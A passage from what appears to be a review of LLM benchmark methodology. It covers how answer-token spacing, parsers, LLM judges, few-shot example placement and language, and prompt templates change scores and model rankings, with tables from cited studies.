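| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67.28 | 68.73 | 1.45 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 57.43 | 57.77 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.17 | 60.28 | 0.11 |

The models gain unequally from including the space, which changes the gap between them. Llama 3.1 8B leads Mistral 7B by 1.3 points with the bare letter and by 3.7 with the space included, so two papers that each scored both models the same way could disagree about whether the lead is worth mentioning.

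The ranking changed in two places. At the top, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 0.4 points when the bare letter was scored and trailed it by 0.6 when the space before the letter was included. Among the small models, Gemma 3 4B Instruct went from 1.2 points ahead of its base version to 0.2 behind. Both swaps were between neighbours with nearly equal scores, and the new leads are within about two standard errors of zero even on a test this long.

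Scores changed more on smaller tests. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, Qwen 2.5 72B rose from 63.3% to 75.0%, moving from 4 points behind Mistral Small 24B to almost 7 ahead. Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B also changed places, but the margins (0.6 and 1.6 points) are too small to be reliable with only 817 questions. The paper's headline figure of an 11% change comes from a very large model, while small models mostly moved by a few points.

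The space also changed calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match how often it is right. The expected calibration error sorts the answers into ten bins by the probability of the chosen letter and compares accuracy with average probability in each bin:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

B_m is the set of answers in bin m, and N is the total number of answers. If a fifth of the answers fall in a bin where the average probability is 0.70 and the accuracy is 0.60, that bin adds 0.2 × 0.10, or 2 points. Including the space reduced Llama 3.1 8B's calibration error from 2.58 to 0.50 and Gemma 3 4B's from 7.40 to 1.74. The instruction-tuned Gemma stayed at about 20, so including the space does not correct a model that is simply overconfident. These differences do not affect an accuracy ranking, but they matter to anyone who uses the probabilities to decide which answers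 to trust.

Most of the team's further checks used only Llama 3.1 8B. With five examples in the prompt, the gain from the space was still 1.9 points. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the gain shrank to 0.5 points and was no longer significant, presumably because the reasoning had already determined the answer. Across five shuffles of the options, the best and worst scores differed by about 1 point, while the space added 1.5 to 2.5 points in every order. The effect disappeared when the options were numbered, because Llama's tokenizer always separates a space from a digit.

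In one variant, the team tested the argument for the bare letter by putting a space before each option in the list, so that "_D" appeared there too. If matching the list helped, the score for "_X" should have gone up, but it fell slightly, from 63.93 to 63.25.

The space mattered more than the order of the options or the style of their labels, but not more than every other change to the prompt, although the paper describes it that way. Putting the options before the question lowered the scores to 44.52 and 48.02, a loss of about 16 points under either method.

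### Five other languages

The same team ran Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU in five other languages.

| Language | "X" | "_X" | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.5 | 63.9 | 2.5 |
| German | 52.9 | 55.2 | 2.3 |
| Spanish | 54.0 | 56.5 | 2.5 |
| French | 53.2 | 56.3 | 3.1 |
| Hindi | 41.8 | 45.5 | 3.7 |
| Chinese | 47.6 | 51.9 | 4.3 |

The gain was largest in Chinese and Hindi, the two languages with the lowest scores. Calibration was also worst in these languages, with errors of 7.2 and 6.4 that both fell to 2.1. So the space can change the measured gap between languages as well as between models. Llama's gap between English and Chinese was 13.9 points with the bare letter and 12.0 with the space included.

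The multilingual evidence covers only one model in each language, so it cannot show a change in ranking. But models gained between 0.1 and 2.5 points in English, and if their gains differ as much in languages where the typical gain is 4 points, more pairs of models should change places there than in English.

Some later studies have followed the recommendation. For example, *Dating the Model* (2026), which studies how the date in a prompt affects scores, cites the 2025 result and reads the answer from the space-plus-letter token. For older scores, readers usually have to check the code to find out which version the team used.

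### Letters the model would not have written

Both versions of letter scoring assume that the model is about to write a letter, but an instruction-tuned model may start with "Sure" instead. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the most probable letter differs from the answer the model goes on to write. They gave six instruction-tuned models the MMLU questions, told them to answer with only a single letter, shuffled the options ten times and used a trained classifier to identify the answer in each response.

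| Model | Answers that differ | Accuracy, written | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3 | 65.9 |

For Llama 2 7B, letter scoring picked a different option from the written answer on half of the questions. The accuracies differ by only 6 points because on many of those questions both answers were wrong, or one method's correct answers offset the other's. The six models rank in the same order under both methods, but Mistral v0.2 leads Llama 2 7B by 12.6 points on written answers and 18.3 points on first-token letter scoring, because letter scoring lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy much more.

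Refusals have the opposite effect. Llama 2 7B refused every question in the "moral scenarios" subject of MMLU, so its written answers scored zero there, while letter scoring still picked an option for each question. Whether to count these refusals as wrong answers depends on whether the tester wants to measure the model's knowledge or its willingness to answer.

These models are from 2023, and the disagreement seems to be smaller for newer ones. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters answer questions about 240 English passages. Whenever their parser found a letter in the written answer, it matched the one picked by comparing the probabilities of the bare letters, without a leading space. In this setup the answer starts on a new line after the chat template, where a bare letter is the natural token. Scoring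 the letters with a leading space instead changed the choice on 2% to 4% of the passages. So the advice to include the space applies to prompts that end in "Answer:", but not to all prompts. It is safest to tokenize the prompt and the answer as one string and check which token the letter becomes.

The main experiment of Guo and colleagues shows that the method can fail badly without any visible sign. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. On 118 of 120 prompts, the most probable next token for Qwen3-4B was a letter, because the model began by answering the quoted question. The median combined probability of the five numbers was about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The scoring software still rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1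 and returned a forecast.

Across the three Qwen3 models, the forecasts were no better than chance at separating questions that a reader got right from those it got wrong. Their AUC, the probability that a right case ranks above a wrong one, was 0.49, where chance is 0.5. Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUC to 0.62. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, had earlier proposed such opening words for ordinary multiple-choice tests.

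A harness will rarely fail this badly on a normal MMLU question, since the prompt tells the model to answer with one of the letters being compared. The same check is still useful there. Guo and colleagues add up the probabilities of the permitted first tokens and treat a median below 0.5 as a warning. In the insect question from Belebele, the probabilities of the four letters added up to 0.68, which is above that threshold.

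Two faults in their results concern tokenization and could affect any letter score. The chat templates of Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B leave out the final space, so the most frequent next token was a plain space (on 30 of 64 prompts for Mistral and 35 for Falcon). For two of the seven models in one comparison, software that tokenizes each option separately gets the same first token for every option, a marker for the start of a word, and so gives them all the same score.

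### Parsers that miss the answer

The alternative is to let the model write and then search its text for the answer. The parser is usually a handful of regular expressions, or search patterns, such as "answer is" followed by a capital letter. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) checked 18 such patterns, first-token probabilities and xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers from text, against the judgement of human annotators. The study tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, only in English. The patterns and first-token probabilities often scored models lower than the humans did, and the extractors based on language models also made systematic errors. A strict format instruction made the answers easier to find but left the models less room to reason before answering.

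How much a parser misses varies widely between small models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives the share of replies in which regular expressions found no answer, shown here for MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options.

| Model | No answer found, MMLU | No answer found, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 94.1% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3 3B | 21.8% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3 1B | 9.0% | 26.0% |
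| Llama 3 8B | 2.6% | 16.1% |
| EuroLLM 9B | 1.2% | 11.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.3% | 3.3% |

EuroLLM 1.7B could not have scored above 5.9% on MMLU with this parser, even if all its answers had been correct. The parser failed more often on Llama 3 3B than on the 1B version, so model size alone does not explain the failures. If Llama 3 3B and Gemma 3 4B both wrote the right answer 60% of the time, and for each model the parser missed right and wrong answers equally often, it would lower Llama's score by 13 percentage points and Gemma's by 0.2.

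A longer list of patterns catches many more replies. *ABCD* (2026) reports that for most of its models the main patterns caught about 98% of replies on the same benchmark, MMLU-Pro. If no pattern matches, the standard MMLU-Pro code takes the last standalone capital letter between A and J, which in English can be the word "I". This rule lowers the share of unparsed replies but also adds some answers that the model never gave.

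Other languages create their own parsing problems. For *MEENA (PersianMMMU)* (2025), a set of Persian exam questions, patterns such as "The correct answer is option 2" failed to match about half of the replies, and the team passed the unmatched replies to GPT-4o-mini. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined a widely available parser for MGSM, a test of arithmetic word problems in several languages. The parser deletes commas, treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, so a German "1.000", meaning one thousand, becomes 1, and a French "3,5" becomes 35.

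However, parsers do not always do worse in weaker languages. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) applied one set of rules to 345,600 replies to the multilingual MMLU. The rules found no option in 1.5% of replies, and this share ranged from 0.9% to 2.3% across question languages. It reached 4.2% for the worst model, so it varied more between models than between languages.

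### Three graders, one ranking

*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a model for European languages, gives the clearest case of a parser changing a ranking. Before choosing a grading method, the team had three models answer 100 questions from each of four English tests. The prompt asked for the words "the answer is X". A parser, three large language models acting as judges, and a human annotator then graded the same 1,200 replies. The judges saw the question, the reply and the correct answer, and decided whether the reply's answer meant the same as the correct one. GPQA contains very hard science questions, and GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems. The table gives the percentage marked correct by the parser and then by the human.

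| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80 → 80 | 79 → 85 | 84 → 89 |
| MMLU-Pro | 59 → 59 | 59 → 73 | 56 → 66 |
| GPQA | 46 → 46 | 54 → 62 | 42 → 50 |
| GSM8K | 82 → 93 | 59 → 90 | 57 → 92 |

On MMLU, the parser scored Gemma one point above Qwen, while the human scored it five points below. The judges also scored Gemma lower, at 80 to Qwen's 84. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA, Gemma beat Llama when the parser scored the answers but lost when the human did. The team attributes these differences to Gemma keeping to the requested format while the other models used bold type, italics or boxes that the parser's patterns did not cover.

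With 100 questions, a gap of 5 points between two models is about one standard error, so the sample does not show that Qwen is better than Gemma at MMLU. (On the full test, graded by the judges, Qwen scores 84.0 and Gemma 80.4.) The parser's effect is much more certain, because all three methods graded the same replies. The parser's errors can be counted exactly from the published correlations between parser and human. Qwen's correlation on MMLU is the value that results if the parser missed 6 of Qwen's 85 right answers and accepted no wrong ones. The correlations for the other 11 combinations of model and test also fit a parser that accepted no wrong answers. In total the parser missed 128 right answers, 59 of them Qwen's, 58 Llama's and 11 Gemma's.

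The judges' scores were within 2 points of the human's in all 12 cases, sometimes slightly higher and sometimes slightly lower. On MMLU-Pro, for example, they gave Gemma 61 and the human gave it 59. The EuroLLM team concluded that formatting should affect scores only in tests of instruction following, and used the judges to grade instruction-tuned models on every test except translation.

None of the three models is small. Small models probably break the format more often, as the parsing failures of Llama 3 3B and EuroLLM 1.7B suggest. The sample also contains only English replies, but the report uses the judges on multilingual tests too.

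### Weak models in low-resource languages

A team comparing 3B models in Hausa or Khmer has to rely mostly on evidence from English, because Wang, Molfese and the EuroLLM team all checked their methods against human judgments in English only.

Letter scoring is most clearly appealing for such models. It needs only one pass through the model, and it doesn't count a badly formatted answer as wrong, a mistake that seems to have pushed some INCLUDE scores below chance. But a weak model may know the answer and still not connect it to a letter, as Falcon 7B's chance-level scores in 2023 suggest. In that case, scoring the answer text is better for a base model, though the wording of the answers can then affect the scores.

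Scoring by answer probabilities can also produce broken scores. The EuroLLM report scores base models by the probability of each answer choice. Two Qwen-3 base models, with 14 and 30 billion parameters, both get exactly 22.7% on the Russian and the Ukrainian MMLU. That is below chance, even though the 14B model gets 62.2% on Russian HellaSwag. The four identical scores seem more likely to come from software that picked the same option every time than from two models with the same gaps in their knowledge.

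Anyone can read a parser's rules, rerun them and look at the replies they missed. Parsing also measures what a user would see. But teams tend to write patterns for the replies they have looked at, and these can miss correct answers from a new model or in a new language. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a successor to INCLUDE, started with a strict rule that accepted only a letter inside a pair of answer tags. After looking at the replies, the team added fallbacks for a letter followed by text, a bare letter and the phrase "answer is". It reports scores with and without the fallbacks, so readers can see how much of a model's result depends on format.

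Language-model judges did best in the English comparison. They are given the right answer and only need to work out which option the reply chose. But weak models write more replies that don't clearly choose an option, and a lenient judge marks some of these correct. The multilingual MMLU study with 345,600 replies first used a judge but dropped it after a human check showed that it accepted too many answers.

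Small models are especially risky as judges. Wang and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, without examples or further training, correctly identified the chosen option in only 35% of replies to opinion questions, compared with 55% for simple string matching. Training it on 80 labelled replies raised this to 96%. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) nevertheless used a 7B model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for the multilingual replies that its patterns missed. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), the grades of an 8B judge trained on English data correlated with the reference grades at 0.84 in English and 0.59 in Basque. Training on several languages raised the Basque correlation to 0.76. Those judges gave marks from 1 to 5, which is harder than finding a letter, so the drop between languages may be smaller for multiple-choice answers.

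For instruction-tuned models, the best compromise is probably a parser that accepts many answer formats, a large judge model for the replies it can't parse, and a person who checks a sample in each language. Every score should appear with the share of unparsed replies, because that share limits how wrong the score can be. If a parser misses some answers but never extracts one the model didn't give, as in the EuroLLM sample, the true score lies between the reported score and that score plus the unparsed share. On the same assumption, Llama 3 3B's true MMLU score could be up to 21.8 points higher than reported, because 21.8% of its replies were unparsed. A model that scores 10 points above it with the same parser may therefore not be more accurate.

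## Moving the few-shot examples around the prompt

Few-shot examples show a model what an answer should look like, so they prevent some of the badly formatted replies that parsers miss. But evaluators also have to decide where in the prompt to put the examples, which language they should be in and how many to include.

In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) gave ten instruction-tuned models the same five examples in four different places in the prompt. Six of the models have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. They ran eight English tests with 200 items each, including MMLU, the ARC science questions, and AG News, where the model sorts news articles into four topics. The models generated their answers at temperature 0, and a parser extracted them.

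### Four prompts for one question

In a chat template, the system message usually holds general instructions and the user message holds the request. The MMLU instruction describes the model as an expert tutor and specifies that the answer should be a JSON object, a simple data format. With the insect question from Belebele in place of an MMLU item, the four prompts would be as follows.

| Placement | System message | User message |
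|---|---|---|
| Start of system | Examples line, five solved examples, instruction | Insect question with its options |
| End of system | Instruction, examples line, five solved examples | Insect question with its options |
| Start of user | Instruction | Examples line, five solved examples, insect question with its options |
| End of user | Instruction | "Answer this question", insect question with its options, examples line, five solved examples |

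The examples line reads "Use the demos below as examples on how to answer the question". The end-of-user prompt has an extra line that the others lack, so the prompts differ in more than the position of the examples. It is also the only prompt that ends with a solved example. A model that continues the text might write a sixth example or comment on the fifth instead of answering the question about insects.

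Cobbina and Zhou define two measures:

accuracy change = accuracy with examples − zero-shot accuracy

prediction change = answers that differ from those with the start-of-user prompt / number of questions

Prediction change is useful because gains and losses can cancel in the accuracy score. When Llama 3 3B got examples at the start of the user message, 10% of its MMLU answers went from wrong to right and 9% from right to wrong, so its accuracy rose by only 1 point although 38 of 200 answers had changed.

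These published counts don't quite match the definition. The caption gives the start-of-user prompt as the baseline, but the start-of-user rows are not zero, so the baseline is probably the zero-shot prompt. The counts also leave out answers that moved from one wrong option to another.

The zero-shot baseline is a bigger problem. For MMLU, the paper's text reports a gain of 18% from examples at the start of the system message. Its significance test starts from an average zero-shot accuracy of 33.6% and finds a gain of about 35 points. In the table of changed answers, the gains and losses of the ten models with start-of-user examples add up to exactly zero. These figures can't all be right, so the accuracy changes are weak evidence of how much examples help. Comparing the placements with each other avoids the problem because it doesn't need a zero-shot baseline.

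### MMLU and ARC

These are the accuracies on MMLU, in percent.

| Model | Start of system | End of system | Start of user | End of user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 50 | 56 | 50 | 38 |
| Llama 3 3B | 59 | 58 | 57 | 23 |
| Qwen 7B | 71 | 70 | 69 | 41 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 45 | 46 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59 | 57 | 58 | 57 |
| Cohere 8B | 94 | 92 | 93 | 5 |
| Cohere 32B | 96 | 97 | 96 | 86 |
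| Mixtral 8x7B | 57 | 59 | 56 | 12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79 | 77 | 81 | 77 |
| Qwen 72B | 83 | 83 | 81 | 82 |

The paper gives its largest effect as 6 points in one place, 20 in another and 50 in a third. The largest in this table is 89 points, for Cohere 8B, but that model's scores look wrong. An 8B model is very unlikely to reach 94% on MMLU when Qwen 72B gets 83%. Its 5% with examples at the end and Mixtral's 12% are both far below chance, which suggests that replies were not parsed.

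Even without the Cohere models, moving the examples to the end of the user message changes the ranking. Llama 3 8B trails Qwen 7B by 11 points when the examples come at the start of the message and leads by 16 when they come at the end, because Qwen 7B's score drops 28 points while Llama 3 8B's barely changes.

On ARC, by contrast, moving the examples from the start to the end of the user message lowered the scores of all six small models by 4 to 7 points and left the models' ranking unchanged, so the effect was almost entirely shared. It isn't obvious why the same change affects two multiple-choice tests so differently.

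Cobbina and Zhou find that larger models react less to where the examples are placed, and they fairly call this a weak scaling law. When the examples moved from the start to the end of the user message, the six small models lost an average of 30 points on MMLU and the four larger ones lost 14. Without Cohere 8B, the small models' average loss falls to 18. The trend is also uneven within the Qwen family, which lost 12 points at 1.5B, 28 at 7B and none at 72B.

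The other tests showed a few exceptions. On AG News, most models' scores barely changed, but Qwen 1.5B's fell from 76% with the examples at the start of the system message to 56% with them at the end of the user message. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, Llama 3 70B did best with the examples at the end. On MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, all ten models scored between 29% and 36% wherever the examples were placed, about what guessing among three labels gives. A 72B model should do much better, so the labels or the parser were probably at fault, and the MNLI results can't be used to judge placement.

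### Placements that testers actually use

Harnesses normally put the examples before the question, as in the Belebele prompt. Letter scoring depends on this order because the prompt has to end where the letter should come. So the practical question is whether the three ordinary placements give different results.

Accuracy differs very little among the three ordinary placements. Averaged over the ten models, MMLU accuracy was 68.9% with the examples at the start of the system message, 69.5% at its end and 68.7% at the start of the user message, but 45.2% at the end of the user message. On ARC and AG News, the three ordinary placements were also within 1.5 points of each other on average. Cobbina and Zhou compared the positions on MMLU with a Wilcoxon test, which checks whether the differences across models lean consistently one way. Accuracy was significantly worse at the end of the user message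 than at each of the other positions, which did not differ significantly from one another.

Individual models do show gaps. Qwen 1.5B, for example, scores 56% with the examples at the end of the system message and 50% in the other two ordinary positions. When two prompts are tested on the same n questions and a share d of the answers changes between right and wrong, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n). For the small models d is typically around 0.15, so with 200 questions the standard error is √(0.15/200), or 2.7 points. Qwen's gap of 6 points is a little over two standard errors. Six small models with three pairs of positions each make 18 comparisons, and about one of them should reach that size by chance. The abstract recommends putting examples at the start of the prompt for the most stable and accurate output. The data support avoiding the end of the user message, but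 not choosing the system message over the start of the user message.

The experiment also left out a common arrangement for chat models, in which each example's question is a user message and its answer is the model's reply. All eight tests are in English, so the results don't show whether a small model with little Khmer training text depends more on its examples in Khmer than in English.

### The language of the examples

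Studies of other languages have varied the language of the examples instead of their position. Belebele used English examples for every language, and ParaEval found that a 1B Spanish model gained 3 points from Spanish examples.

Tu, Xue and Shi (2025), in *Blessing of Multilinguality*, compared few-shot examples in English, in a single other major language, in a random mix of major languages, and in the language of the question ("native"). They tested six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and two commercial ones, always with English instructions and six examples, each as its own exchange. In two of the three tests, the training items were parallel translations, so only the language of the examples changed between conditions.

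The three tests were MGSM, a set of arithmetic problems; XCOPA, where the model picks the more plausible of two causes or effects; and XL-WiC, where it decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In languages with less training data, such as Bengali, Swahili and Estonian, mixed examples beat English ones in 18 of 24 combinations of model and test. Native examples beat mixed ones in 22 of 24.

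For the ranking of models, the size of each model's gain matters more. These are average XCOPA accuracies over the seven less-resourced languages.

| Model | English examples | Mixed examples | Native examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 66.1 | 71.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 62.3 | 63.8 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.7 | 64.6 | 67.7 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 62.3 | 62.9 | 70.9 |

Llama 3.1 8B ranks last with English examples, 8.8 points behind Qwen2.5, and first with native-language examples, 3.9 points ahead of it. The order of the two models also flips on MGSM, where Qwen2.5 leads Llama by 2.3 points with English examples and trails it by 8.2 with native-language ones. These reversals are clearer than anything in the placement study, and careful testers have used both prompts.

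Tu and colleagues checked their gains with McNemar's test, using a version with a small correction:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of questions that only the first prompt got right, and c the number that only the second did. A χ² above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The test also applies to the placement results for Qwen 7B, if their baseline was the zero-shot prompt. With examples at the start of the user message, 11 answers improved and 10 got worse, so χ² = 0. With examples at the end, 13 improved and 67 got worse, so χ² = 35. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, mixed and native examples significantly beat English ones on all three tests.

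Answer format seems to account for part of these gains. XL-WiC has two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.7% in Persian with English examples and 62.3% with Persian ones. On XCOPA, which also has two options, Aya Expanse 8B averaged 26.5% with English examples. Scores that far below chance again suggest that the models answered in the wrong format, and each model had only ten tokens to answer.

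Tu and colleagues found further evidence of this when they kept the English examples and put an unrelated sentence from FLORES before each. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.5% on XCOPA when the added sentences were in English and 64.7% when they were in several languages, almost as high as with mixed-language examples. Unrelated sentences can't teach a model which cause is more plausible, so the gain must come from something else. Perhaps they prepare the model to handle a prompt that isn't all English. Qwen2.5 7B gained less than one point from the multilingual sentences.

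Native examples are hard to find in many languages, but machine-translated English examples can often replace them. When Tu and colleagues ran the English examples through Google Translate, Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.5% on XCOPA, 1.1 points below its score with native examples. Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral NeMo scored 1.5 and 2.5 points below theirs. Translated examples therefore look like a better default than English ones for comparisons in low-resource languages. The choice matters less in the major languages, where Llama 3.1 averaged 89.6% on XCOPA with mixed examples and 90.8% with native ones.

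### The number of examples

The evidence on the number of examples is more limited. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) tested five models on 200 English articles from AG News, with zero to eight examples in the prompt. Only one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, is small. The paper reports macro F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each of the four topics and averages the scores, here multiplied by 100.

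| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 83.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 87.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 89.8 | 91.2 |

Llama 3.1 8B trails Llama 3.3 70B by 38 points without examples, leads it by 23 with two examples, and trails it by 23 with eight. With 200 articles, the 95% interval around each score is roughly 4 to 6 points either way, so the choice of articles does not explain these swings.

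The number of examples may not explain these results either. Dwivedi and Soni used one fixed set for each count and sorted the examples by topic. Two examples can cover at most two of the four topics, and the last example always came from the same topic. A different set of eight might not have hurt Llama 3.1 8B. They would have needed to test several sets for each count to separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of which ones they selected.

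The parser also caused errors here. With five examples, the original parser found no label in 76% of Llama 3.3 70B's replies and gave the model a score of 25.6. A corrected parser raised the score to 78.5. Dwivedi and Soni say the original parser missed labels inside longer sentences. But their published code searches for a label anywhere in the reply, so it should have found "World" in the sentence they give as an example. The cause of the failures is therefore unclear. The 53-point error is about twice the largest loss they attribute to the examples.

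There is little reason to prefer any particular number of examples. Five is a convention, and a comparison is easier to reproduce when every model gets the same five examples than when each gets the number that works best for it.

### Should each model get its best template?

However, if Llama does best with two examples and GPT-4o-mini with eight, any single number of examples favours one of them. The same is true of the prompt's wording and of the examples' language and position. One solution is to tune the prompt for each model. Cobbina and Zhou suggest going further and choosing the position of the examples separately for each question, by a vote among similar questions whose best position is known.

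The best prompt template for one model is often not the best for another. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) compared human-written templates for dozens of datasets on two very small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B. The best template was the same for both models on only about 30% of the datasets, and the worst was the same on about 43%. The datasets have about six templates each on average, so two models choosing at random would agree on roughly 17%. Agreement on the best template is above chance, but too low to assume that a template tuned on one model will be best for another.

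The finding is of limited use here because Sadrieh fine-tuned both models and mainly scored generated text by its overlap with a reference answer. Agreement may be higher or lower for developers' released models. Noise alone can also reverse the order of two templates with nearly equal scores, which would lower the agreement even if the same templates suited both models.

A second result from Sadrieh explains why a "best template" is a shaky idea even for one model. Take two questions and two templates, and suppose that template 1 gets only the first question right and template 2 gets only the second. Both templates score 50%, so the dataset average shows no difference, yet every answer depends on the template. Sadrieh measures this as

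interaction fraction = 1 − (gap between best and worst template on the dataset average) / (average gap between best and worst template on each question)

In the example, the share of single-question instability that disappears when average scores are compared is 1 − 0/1 = 1. Across 11 test datasets and four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, this share averaged 54%. It was above 70% for most models on ANLI, which tests whether one text follows from another, but only 15% on HellaSwag. Choosing the template with the best average score would not remove the instability.

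When Sadrieh ranked the answer options by log-probability instead of scoring generated text, the gap between the best and worst templates shrank for all four models.

### Fixed, best or averaged

The XCOPA results above can show how much the reporting method matters, if the three kinds of examples count as three templates.

| Reported score | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
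|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template (English examples) | 55.9 | 62.3 | 64.7 | 62.3 |
| Best template per model | 71.6 | 67.6 | 67.7 | 70.9 |
| Average over the three | 64.6 | 64.6 | 65.7 | 65.4 |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.7 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 8.7 |

The same runs give different rankings depending on how the template is chosen. Llama comes last when every model uses the template with English examples, and first when each model uses its best template. The four models' average scores across templates are within about a point of each other.

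A fixed template takes little compute, is easy to reproduce, and is the only option for most readers who want to compare a new model with published scores. However, it can suit one model badly, and readers can't tell this from a single score.

Reporting each model's score with its best template gives every model a fair chance and suits developers who will tune a prompt anyway. But taking the maximum of several scores inflates the result. If six templates are equally good and each score has an independent random error of 2 points, the highest of the six will be about 2.5 points too high on average. The real inflation is smaller because templates tested on the same questions share some of their error. Models with less stable scores gain more from taking the maximum, as do models whose developers tried more templates. Choosing the template on one set of questions and reporting the score on another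 avoids this inflation. That is easy on Global MMLU and harder on a test with 250 questions per language.

*Evalita-LLM* (Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues, 2025) is an Italian benchmark with ten tasks. It runs each of the six multiple-choice tasks with six prompts, because one prompt may work well with one model and very badly with another. Averaging over the prompts helps because these interactions between prompt and model partly cancel. If changing the template shifts the gap between two models with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average gap over six unrelated templates has a standard deviation of 3/√6, or about 1.2 points.

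The average depends on which templates are included, however. In the XCOPA table, it gives English examples the same weight as native ones, although every model did best with native examples and a tester who had them would use them. A prompt that a sensible user would avoid therefore lowers Llama's average. Magnini and colleagues tried candidate prompts on a set of development models and discarded those that worked for none of them, but the remaining prompts may favor models similar to the development set.

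For small multilingual models, the most informative report would probably give the average, lowest and highest scores over several reasonable templates, all with examples in the language of the question. If one model leads under every template, the choice of template doesn't affect the ranking, but if the lead changes, as it does between Llama and Qwen2.5, a single score is not enough to tell which model is better.

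## Translation prompts: templates, example counts and surplus text

A translation score depends on every character the model writes, whereas a multiple-choice score depends on one letter or option. A poor prompt can lower the translation score because the model fails to identify the task as translation, or because it translates well but adds text that the metric counts as errors.

### Six templates and three different leaders

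Zebaze, Sagot and Bawden (2024), in *In-Context Example Selection via Similarity Search Improves Low-Resource Machine Translation*, compared six templates before choosing one for a larger study. Three base models with about 7 billion parameters translated 1,012 FLORES sentences from English into French, German, Swahili and Wolof, both without examples and with five random ones. The metric was BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation in sequences of one to four words.

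The table shows each template with a sample sentence filled in (a slash marks a line break) and the French scores with zero and then five examples.

| | Prompt | BLOOM 7B1 | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | English / I live in Paris. / translates into / French / | 2.6 → 46.6 | 8.9 → 48.3 | 10.2 → 45.4 |
| T2 | English / I live in Paris. / translates into / Français / | 14.1 → 46.9 | 14.4 → 48.1 | 11.0 → 45.3 |
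| T3 | English: I live in Paris. / French: | 10.5 → 46.4 | 26.4 → 47.0 | 19.3 → 41.3 |
| T4 | English: I live in Paris. / Français: | 22.8 → 46.6 | 24.2 → 46.8 | 28.2 → 41.3 |
| T5 | English sentence / I live in Paris. / French translation / | 27.5 → 46.7 | 44.6 → 48.0 | 5.3 → 45.2 |
| T6 | English sentence / I live in Paris. / Traduction en français / | 41.7 → 47.0 | 40.8 → 48.1 | 8.4 → 45.3 |

T2 differs from T1 only in replacing "French" with "Français". This change raised the zero-shot score of BLOOM by 11.5 points, Mistral by 5.5 and Llama by 0.8. The average gain of 5.9 points is the shared effect of the setting. The model-by-setting interaction is each model's difference from that average, which was 5.6 points above for BLOOM and 5.1 below for Llama. Although all three models had the same settings in each comparison, Llama led BLOOM by 7.6 points with T1 and trailed it by 3.1 with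 T2.

Without examples in the prompt, Llama scores highest with templates T1 and T4, BLOOM with T6, and Mistral with T2, T3 and T5. Zebaze and colleagues suspect that a prompt ending in the target language keeps the model writing in that language. The results for T1 and T2 fit this explanation, but the French ending of T6 lowered Mistral's score by 3.8 points compared with T5, and a German ending cut BLOOM's German score from 6.6 to 1.3.

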